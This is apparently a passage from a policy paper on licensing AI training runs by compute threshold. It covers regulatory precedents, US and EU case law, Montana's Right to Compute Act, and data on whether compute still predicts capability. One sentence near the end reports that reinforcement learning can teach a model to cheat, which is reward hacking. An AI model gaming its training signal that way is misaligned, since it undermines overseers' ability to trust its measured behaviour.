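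The Inquiries also show how hard it is to define a kind of computation by what it does. Counting operations avoids this problem.

### Permission to ask questions

No country appears to require a licence to calculate an average or fit a regression. The controls on statistics apply to collecting the data. China has the clearest permit system. Under measures its National Bureau of Statistics issued in 2004, foreign organisations could not conduct surveys in China themselves and had to hire a firm with a special permit. The firm's permit was enough for market research, but officials had to approve each social survey. The rules also covered Chinese researchers if foreigners paid for the survey or were to receive its results.

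These rules created a licence that officials could use to block questions the government disliked. But the rules depended on the client being foreign, much as export controls depend on a foreign recipient, and a permitted firm could analyse the answers with any method on any machine.

American law also requires permits for surveys, but the requirement applies to the government. A federal agency generally needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it asks ten or more people the same questions. The main aim is to reduce paperwork for the public.

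### Software in aircraft and hospitals

In most of the world, anyone may write a program without permission. Officials intervene when someone wants to use it where a failure could kill people, and the rules are stricter when a failure could do more harm.

Aircraft software is the most developed case. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one way to show that software is safe. It sorts software into five levels according to what would happen if it failed:

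| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program acts on five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the wheels are on the ground, testing every combination would take 2^5 = 32 tests. The standard's method needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so six may be enough. With 20 conditions, testing every combination would take over a million tests, while the standard's method might need as few as 21.

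The same code could be level A in the flight controls and level E in the seat-back entertainment system. The FAA approves the aircraft or equipment that contains the code rather than licensing the code by itself. The manufacturer needs that approval before airlines can use the product.

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors, and several died. The FDA normally requires full approval for high-risk medical devices, including software, while many moderate-risk products need only clearance as substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

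Congress narrowed the FDA's authority over software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration, general wellness apps, many electronic patient records, and programs that only store or display laboratory results. It also exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA kept its authority over programs that analyse medical images.

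A program that applies published guidelines and lists the ones it used can meet the condition about doctors more easily than a large neural network, whose developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Here the law treats a system's opacity as a reason to regulate it, regardless of how much computing the system took.

These examples show that some software needs prior approval, but regulators require it only when a product is close to reaching the public. An aircraft maker can write flight software and run it on a simulator without FAA approval, because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody.

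### What Sweden predicts for a low threshold

| Activity | What needed permission | Grade | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish computer files on people, to 1982 | Almost every file | Licence | Narrowed in 1982 |
| Swedish files, 1982 to 1998 | Sensitive files; owners of others notified the Board | Licence for some, registration for the rest | Permits abolished in 1998 |
| French government files, from 1978 | New files on citizens | Close to a licence | Revised in 2004 |
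| French company files, from 1978 | Nothing, but companies had to declare them | Registration | Authorisation for risky files from 2004; most formalities ended in 2018 |
| British computer files, under the 1984 Act | Registration, which the Registrar could refuse | Registration | Replaced by simpler notification, then by a fee |
| Processing of personal data in the EU, from 1995 | Nothing in most cases, but organisations had to notify | Registration | Abolished in 2018 |
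| American data processing over telephone lines | Nothing | None | Left unregulated in 1971 |
| Surveys in China for foreign clients | The survey firm, and each social survey | Licence | Permit system set out in 2004 |
| Aircraft software | Use in an approved aircraft | Licence for a use | In force |
| Medical software | Sale of riskier products | Licence for a use | Narrowed in 2016 |

Sweden's original law had, in effect, a threshold of zero, and most of the Board's trouble came from the number of cases. A licence to train models above 10^26 operations would avoid that problem for now, since outside estimates put only three models above that level by May 2026. If each application took one specialist ten weeks, an office of 25 specialists working 50 weeks a year could decide 125 applications, more than enough for the three models, or for the eighteen above 10^25.

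The margin disappears quickly if permission is also needed for changes, as it was in Sweden. If the developers of those eighteen models each updated their model once a month, the office would receive 216 applications a year. If the threshold were 10^23 operations, it would also receive applications from universities and small companies, and more of them as chips became cheaper. The Swedish record suggests that officials would rubber-stamp the routine applications, spend their remaining time on doubtful ones, and inspect fewer of the developers who worried them most.

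The law would also be harder to enforce. Since 100 chips are enough for a run of 10^23 operations, developers of small models could ignore it about as easily as Swedes with websites did, and the burden would fall on those who applied for a licence.

A numerical threshold would let officials decide who had to apply without first judging which data were sensitive, which was one difficulty in Sweden.

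The Swedish case is also evidence against the fear that a licensing office will always try to expand. The Board asked to give up most of its permits, and successive reforms loosened the system. But parliament took almost ten years after that request to abolish permits, and in that time computers went from specialist equipment to ordinary office tools. A low compute threshold would need a much faster way to release models from the licence, such as raising the threshold automatically each year.

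## What a lack of precedent means in court

American judges weigh a rule's novelty differently depending on who made it. They are suspicious when a federal agency claims a sweeping power under an old law never used that way before. When Congress passes an unusual law, its novelty is at most a warning sign. If a rule restricts speech, judges care mainly about what it stops people from saying, however old or new it is. Courts could therefore strike down a licensing requirement for training AI models if an agency imposed it under an old law, but uphold the same requirement if Congress enacted it.

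### Agencies and old statutes

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Many of the statutes that grant these powers are old and broad, so lawyers argue about whether a phrase from 1970 covers a problem that arose in 2020. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance has to show that Congress clearly authorised it.

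Judges look closely at past practice because officials tend to use the powers they have. If none of them has used a particular power in decades, Congress probably never granted it. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned this way in 1941, when the Supreme Court stopped the Federal Trade Commission from policing a candy maker's sales within a single state.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards. The rule, issued in November 2021, told employers with at least 100 staff to require Covid vaccination or weekly tests, and it covered about 84 million workers. OSHA relied on its power to issue emergency standards against grave dangers at work. It had used that power nine times before, never so broadly. Opponents had challenged six of those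 standards, and courts had upheld only one in full. The Court blocked the rule because the challengers were likely to win. It called the "lack of historical precedent", together with the breadth of the power OSHA claimed, a "telling indication" that the agency had gone too far. But it said OSHA could still regulate narrower risks, such as those to researchers who work with the virus.

Five months later, in West Virginia v. EPA, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) rejected the legal theory behind the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 climate plan. The plan would have cut coal's share of American electricity from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030, mainly by making power companies shift production to gas, wind and solar. The statute told the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which could loosely include moving production from coal to wind. The Court required "clear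 congressional authorization" in addition to a plausible reading of the statute. It noted that the agency had previously based its limits on making each plant run more cleanly, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme. The agency had also admitted that it needed new expertise to predict how the electricity system would behave.

The Court also counted it against an agency to have asked Congress for a power without getting it, so the bill that BIS supported could hurt its defence of the remote access rule. An agency that used an existing statute to license AI training would face many of the same objections. No agency has openly done this before, Congress has not passed any of the licensing proposals it has seen, and officials have only begun to learn how to judge a frontier model.

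### The tariff ruling of 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

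Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion uses the lack of precedent twice. In the section on the major questions doctrine, which only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts found it telling that no President had used the Act to impose a tariff in half a century. In the section on the Act's wording, which all six justices in the majority joined, he cited Frankfurter's 1941 opinion and treated the fact that no President had found a tariff power in the Act as "strong evidence that it does not exist". Past practice therefore matters even to the three liberal justices, who did not rely on the doctrine.

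President Nixon's 10% surcharge on imports in 1971 was a weak precedent and didn't help the government. His administration relied on a forerunner of the 1977 Act only after importers sued, and the surcharge lasted less than five months.

The government also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed, noting that dozens of emergencies under the Act remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. They also refused an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress in peacetime. The three dissenters would have made that exception. A company challenging an AI export rule could therefore expect at most three votes for applying the doctrine, and perhaps fewer, because the President has some independent power over foreign affairs.

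*The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), by the law professor Ronald Levin in The Regulatory Review, concludes that the doctrine now looks weaker. Justice Barrett described the version she supports as ordinary interpretation, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have upheld the tariffs without the doctrine. But a future AI regulator that bases a licensing scheme on an old statute would still be vulnerable in court if ordinary interpretation also counts decades of non-use against an agency.

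### The Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110 is the closest to a test case for compute thresholds, although no court ever ruled on its reporting duty. Section 4.2 required reports "on an ongoing basis", as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes, and relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Section 705 of that Act lets the President obtain information and require reports as needed to administer the Act, or to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

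In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it every quarter if they planned a large enough training run within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would have to cover safety tests and the security of model weights, but could also cover other topics.

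Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, accepted that the proposed duty was new, since it had no end date and governments had mostly used section 705 for single surveys of particular industries. Bullock still thought it lawful because the Act does not prevent continuous surveys and defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. There was also a small precedent, as the same part of the Commerce Department had surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

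In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) took the opposite view, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies of critical goods and that AI was not in short supply. The power to collect information exists to serve the Act's purposes, but Biden's order also cited fraud, bias and lost jobs. The order might also raise a major question on this argument, though Mehra had no figures for its cost.

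The two positions are closer than they look. Mehra thought a President could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, provided the order tied the duty to specific threats. The tariff case also differs because the 1977 Act never mentions tariffs, while section 705 explicitly mentions requiring reports, as Biden's order did. The burden was also small, since companies mainly had to answer questions. A court would probably have upheld the duty for questions about military uses, cyberattacks and stolen weights, but might have struck down questions about bias.

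A legal challenge would probably also have needed a willing plaintiff. Bullock thought only the AI laboratories could sue, and none of those that commented on the proposal objected to mandatory reporting in principle. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

A requirement to get a licence before training would be much harder to defend under section 705, which lets the government ask a company what it is doing but not forbid it. A government that claimed the power to forbid training would be reading the Act broadly, much as Trump's lawyers read the word "regulate".

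### When Congress writes the rule

The major questions doctrine applies to powers that agencies claim under statutes. If Congress passed a law that clearly required a compute licence, a challenger would have to show that the law was unconstitutional. Two earlier cases show how a law's novelty matters in that kind of challenge.

Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2010) concerned a board that Congress had created in 2002 to supervise auditors after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members only for good cause, and the justices assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for good cause too. The Court held, five to four, that this double protection left the President too little control. It quoted a lower-court dissent by Brett Kavanaugh, now a justice, which said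 the lack of historical precedent was perhaps the most telling indication of a severe constitutional problem. The Court removed only the members' extra job protection, and the board went on supervising auditors.

In National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012), the Court considered a requirement in President Obama's health care law that most Americans have health insurance or pay a penalty. Congress had never before made people buy a product just because they lived in the country. Roberts treated this novelty as a reason to look harder at the law, but not as enough to decide the case. He wrote that "legislative novelty is not necessarily fatal; there is a first time for everything", and then quoted the warning from Free Enterprise Fund. Five justices concluded that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to people who were doing nothing. A different majority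 of five, also including Roberts, upheld the penalty as a tax.

A compute law would avoid both problems. A company that spends $140 million on a training run, with chips and electricity bought in a national market, is already engaged in commerce. Congress could create a legal problem by making a licensing agency's leaders very hard to dismiss, but that is true of an agency for any industry.

A lack of precedent is also weaker evidence against regulators' power over AI training than it was in the disputes over tariffs and vaccines. It matters only if earlier officials had a reason to use the power. Presidents faced trade deficits for decades without using the 1977 Act to impose tariffs, and workplaces had infectious diseases long before Covid. Nobody could run 10^26 operations on one model until recently, so it means little that Congress didn't regulate such runs in 1990. Critics have a better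 argument about general computation, since powerful computers have existed for decades and Congress has never required Americans to get permission to use them at home.

Gun regulation is the main area where a lack of precedent can be almost enough to invalidate a law. Since New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen (2022), a government defending a restriction on guns has had to show that it fits the country's historical tradition of regulating them, although the Court said in 2024 that an exact historical match is not required. A similar test would greatly help opponents of compute licences, but the Court adopted this one for the Second Amendment, and no amendment deals specifically with computers.

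### Source code and permission to speak

Critics' best precedents are the free speech cases from the dispute over encryption exports. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires official permission for it.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and officials said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code (the text of a program as a programmer writes it) to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had very wide discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to answer to a court. The Ninth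 Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

In 2000, the Sixth Circuit also held in Peter Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Source code can also make a computer do something, however, and the court said judges should take this into account when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new, looser export rules.

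In 2001, the Second Circuit ruled for the government's side in Universal City Studios v. Corley. Eric Corley's hacker magazine, *2600*, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but upheld an order to take it down because the law targeted what the program did, regardless of what it expressed.

The three courts agreed that source code can be speech, so later cases are likely to depend on how closely judges examine the rule:

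- Strict review usually applies when a rule depends on what the speech is about. The government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- Intermediate review applies when a rule has another aim but still burdens expression. The interest must be important and unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than it needs to.
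- If the rule does not affect speech at all, the government usually needs only a rational reason.

Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* gives the example of a city that limits the volume of outdoor music. The limit is constitutional if it applies to all amplified music, but not if it applies to only one genre.

It is unclear where model weights fit. A programmer can learn the idea in Bernstein's source code by reading it, but nobody learns much from reading a trillion numbers. However, researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, which looks more like scientific communication than selling a machine.

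### Does a limit on computing limit speech?

Supporters of a limit can argue that it applies to the calculation, not to anything the model later writes. The article in Scientific American compares this with driverless cars. Writing the car's software may be expressive, but the software's decisions about when to brake are not, so the First Amendment does not prevent traffic rules for such cars. Supporters could add that an artist who wants AI images can still use thousands of smaller models, and that any effect on that artist is incidental.

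The reply is that generative AI exists largely to produce text, images, music and video, so a cap on training would have much more than an incidental effect on what people could make with it. A 1983 Supreme Court case supports this view. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation papers owed the tax in 1974. The Court struck the tax down, partly because it singled out the press and partly because it fell on so few papers. Compute is a little like ink, and a threshold of 10^26 operations also affects only a handful of companies.

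The comparison does not hold if the law has a good reason, unrelated to expression, for choosing those companies. In 1986 the Court let New York close a bookshop where people were selling sex, because the law applied to any premises used for prostitution and had nothing to do with books. A compute law that aims to prevent theft of weights or autonomous cyberattacks looks more like New York's law. A compute law is harder to defend on this ground if the danger is what a model tells people, such as how to grow a pathogen, because the government's concern would then be the content of the answer.

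The state laws cover only foundation models, which also helps the critics slightly because most of those models produce language. A judge might see this limit as a distinction based on risk, or as singling out the models people use to write. Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech.

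### Montana's right to compute

Supporters of a right to compute have turned to legislation without waiting for the courts. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is roughly strict scrutiny, which courts normally reserve for rules on the content of speech and a few other subjects.

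The Act's definitions are broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography, in "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", and the government actions covered include permits. An interest is compelling only if the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means, and the listed examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. Catastrophic risk is not listed, but the list is not exhaustive, and the preamble mentions industry leaders' concerns about high risks to public safety.

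If a later law made unlicensed training illegal, the government could argue that it was no longer a lawful purpose under the Act, which would leave the right with little force. The Act's reference to restrictions on computing "which infringes" on property and expression is also ambiguous. It could mean either that every such restriction infringes on those rights or that the test applies only to restrictions that do.

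The Act binds only Montana's state and local governments. It cannot stop a federal law, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and the Act itself disclaims any effect on federal laws. It also cannot protect a Montana company from California's rules when the company does business there. Montana's legislature can amend or repeal the Act, so it mainly restrains state agencies, cities and counties. The legislature did declare that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression contain a right to compute, and that right would be much more durable if Montana's courts agreed.

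Montana's law places one duty on AI users. An organisation that uses a critical AI system to control infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy, but only after it starts using the system. The Mackinac Center says the law also requires a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews, but the enacted text contains neither.

Other states have been slower. New Hampshire's House killed a proposed constitutional amendment in January 2026, but passed an ordinary bill in March after a committee backed it 15 to 0. In May the Senate sent that bill to "interim study", according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms it did not become law. Ohio's bill had four hearings by early 2026 and was still in a House committee in March. It will lapse if it does not pass by the end of December, when the legislative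 session ends. South Carolina's bill went to a committee in January.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, is promoting a version without Montana's rule on infrastructure. In its guide for lawmakers, ALEC warns that broad licensing regimes could keep new companies out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

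### Proportionality in the European Union

EU courts do not treat novelty as a sign that a law is invalid. Challengers usually argue that the law lacks a legal basis, meaning an article of the EU treaties that allows it, or that it is disproportionate.

The AI Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to improve its single market. The Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising in 2000 because much of it did not help trade between member states, but in 2004 it upheld a ban on selling snus, a moist oral tobacco, under the same power. A licence or even a ban could therefore qualify under Article 114 if different national AI rules would otherwise divide the market. A law written purely for national security would be harder to justify, because the treaties leave national security to the member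 states.

A proportionate measure is suitable for its aim, goes no further than necessary and does not impose excessive burdens for what it achieves. The Court usually gives the legislature wide discretion on economic rules, but reviews a law more strictly when it seriously interferes with fundamental rights. In 2014 it annulled a directive that made telecoms companies store data on almost everyone's calls, because the directive covered people with no connection to crime. The AI Act's threshold looks much easier to defend. It covers few models, the provider of a model above 10^25 operations can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can update the figure.

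### Three statutes

A government could require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, require a licence to train them, or ban the publication of their weights. No court has ruled on any of these rules, so the entries in the table are predictions.

| Rule | US agency, under the Defense Production Act | Act of Congress | Montana agency or city | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
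| Reporting duty | Probably valid on security questions | Very likely valid if it asks for facts | May escape the Act's test, since it restricts no one's use | Already law, at 10^25 |
| Licence to train | Almost certainly invalid | Uncertain; depends on evidence and procedure | Probably invalid | Possible, if lighter duties would not be enough |
| Ban on publishing weights | Almost certainly invalid | Most open to a speech challenge | Probably invalid | Hard to justify without evidence about the models it covers |

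Congress could clearly impose the reporting duty under its power over commerce, but a required report is also compelled speech. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the judges thought it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to report how many operations a run used, how the company protects the weights and the results of testing whether the model helps with biological weapons would be much safer from such a challenge than a duty to explain how the model treats misinformation.

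A licence to train would probably survive if judges regarded training as ordinary industrial activity, because the government would need only a rational basis for it. Under intermediate review, the government would need evidence that the harms are real, not merely conjectural, a standard the Supreme Court applied to cable television rules in 1994. That evidence would be hard to provide for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, although the Hugging Face breach would help. Procedure would matter too. In 1965 the Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films, partly because the censors did not have to act quickly or go to court to defend a refusal. In 2002 it held that even a permit system that ignores content needs adequate standards for officials to follow. Congress would do better to list the required tests and security measures, set a deadline for decisions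 and provide a right of appeal than to let an official refuse any run that seems too dangerous.

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, sees little risk that requiring a licence would violate a general right to liberty. But the government would have to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because due process usually entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes such an interest away. If the agency withdrew a licence halfway through a $140 million training run, the developer's right to a hearing could depend on whether it had lost property or only a permission. Aaron Scher, who worked on the draft treaty, supervised Mark's project.

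The ban on publishing weights is closest to the rule that Bernstein fought. The government would cite Corley and argue that it is restricting what the file can do. A ban on publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would ignore content, which points to intermediate review, but it would also block harmless models. Congress could limit the ban to models that give real help with weapons. That would burden less speech, but judges would have more reason to think that the law depends on the content of the model's output. Biden's Diffusion Rule avoided the issue by exempting published weights.

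A judge would also have to decide whether to suspend the ban while the case continued. Leaving in force a ban that later proved unlawful would have delayed the developer's publication by a year or two. If the judge suspended the ban and the government later won, nobody could recall the copies already released. Judge Warren relied on a similar imbalance to keep the hydrogen bomb article out of print in 1979.

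## Does training compute still show which models are most capable?

A government defending a compute threshold in court will need evidence that high operation counts are associated with dangerous abilities. Buck's comparison with policing wire fraud by the kilowatt-hour depends on whether that link exists. Training compute was a fairly good indicator of what a model could do when lawmakers chose the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but it is now a much weaker one. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier.

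### The scaling laws

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. They used loss, which falls as a model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The improvement was small but very regular, and models with lower loss were usually better at other tasks too.

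For a few years the biggest model was usually the best. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-3, from 2020, at 3 × 10^23 operations and that of GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10^25, nearly seventy times as many. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 joint analysis by writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The number of operations was therefore a rough measure of a model's size and how much text it had learned from.

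Even then, training compute indicated capability only among models trained by the same method. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. According to the 2025 analysis, if only pre-training had improved, lawmakers could have kept up by updating the threshold periodically. But developers also changed what they do after pre-training.

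### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, and they published the December figures. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account. McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that many of the 2026 models took far fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even without limiting its own pace.

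Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times as much compute as the outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Four years of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have brought training compute to about 5 × 10^27 operations, more than fifty times the American threshold.

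This wasn't entirely new. In February 2025 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick passed on a clarification from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів* reported in Ukrainian. At the prices used earlier, $40 million buys about 3 × 10^25 operations. Mollick also reported that future models would be much larger, but most of those released since seem to have stayed under the threshold.

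The disclosure does not rule out larger runs. It covers only "most" models and names none, so Anthropic could still have trained Mythos 5 with 1.3 × 10^27 operations, as *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses it probably did. The disclosure also leaves out unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic has kept internal, and the strongest, from November, scores 186.3 on the company's index of capabilities, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Nobody has said how much compute those three took.

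California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the state's law does not require a published report for a Claude model trained with less, even if it was the best in the world when it was released. Anthropic may remain a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not apply to models below the threshold.

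Anthropic has been asking for a lower threshold since June. When it supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point, and it now proposes 10^25 for large developers, the figure in its draft federal bill. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish's view that the change may affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. The comparison is a guess, since Anthropic can't see its rivals' totals, but it implies that a fair number of Claude models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. EconoTimes' figure of about 10^27 for the leading models was therefore at least ten times too high for most Claude models.

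McCandlish also argues that 10^26 alone misses capable models, and IT之家 reports that he gave the July breach of Hugging Face as a case that escaped regulation for this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI left the internal research model behind the breach unsupervised for a week. If OpenAI used fewer than 10^26 operations to train that model, California's duty to report critical safety incidents did not apply to it. The example is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because developers usually keep these totals secret.

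### Equal pre-training, unequal models

Kaplan published the compute figures as part of an argument about a different measure, pre-training loss. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric average, assuming natural logarithms).

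Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss figures and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Reports of the essay present these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical method from educational testing to combine results on many benchmarks into one score for each model (hugobowne, *Epoch AI*). Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores do not match the public ones.

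| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss differently, so their loss figures can be compared only within each company. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal set-up, but tested OpenAI's models as they are available to the public.

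OpenAI's o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the loss is the same within each pair. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores lower than o1 and o3.

Two models with equal loss may still differ in training compute, because the state laws count reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In their 2025 analysis, the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers estimated that o1's reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and o1, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from 50% to 95%. Some of this gain came from letting o1 think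 for longer when it answered. The researchers thought the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had used the same extra compute for more pre-training. They were guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and the identical losses suggest that they were right.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a Chinese model, shows the same pattern with less guesswork. It scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

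GPT-4.5 was one of the three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 in May, while o1 and o3 were not on that list. A rule at 10^26 would therefore have covered GPT-4.5, which scores 137, and missed o1 and o3, which score 142.5 and 149. Lockwood (2026), who spent that period supporting the training of a very large model, writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that OpenAI used the whole of a new supercomputer on a successor to GPT-4, got a model that "wasn't very good" and withdrew it in July 2025. The description fits GPT-4.5.

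Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's chart that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pre-training loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

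Pre-training has since become important again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken six and a half years at the old rate but takes 11 months at the new one. These figures can't show how much of the change came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that part of the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

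### Loss as a substitute for compute

Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can monitor and understand their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips. A developer can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning, the stage with the largest known risks of teaching a model to cheat.

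Kaplan uses loss for research but objects to using it as a limit for several reasons. It misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. A developer could also easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't buy models for their loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. By contrast, to make a model look weaker on a broad set of tests, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

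Compute is harder to distort in this way, as Heim and Koessler argued, though better methods wear the measure down without anyone cheating.

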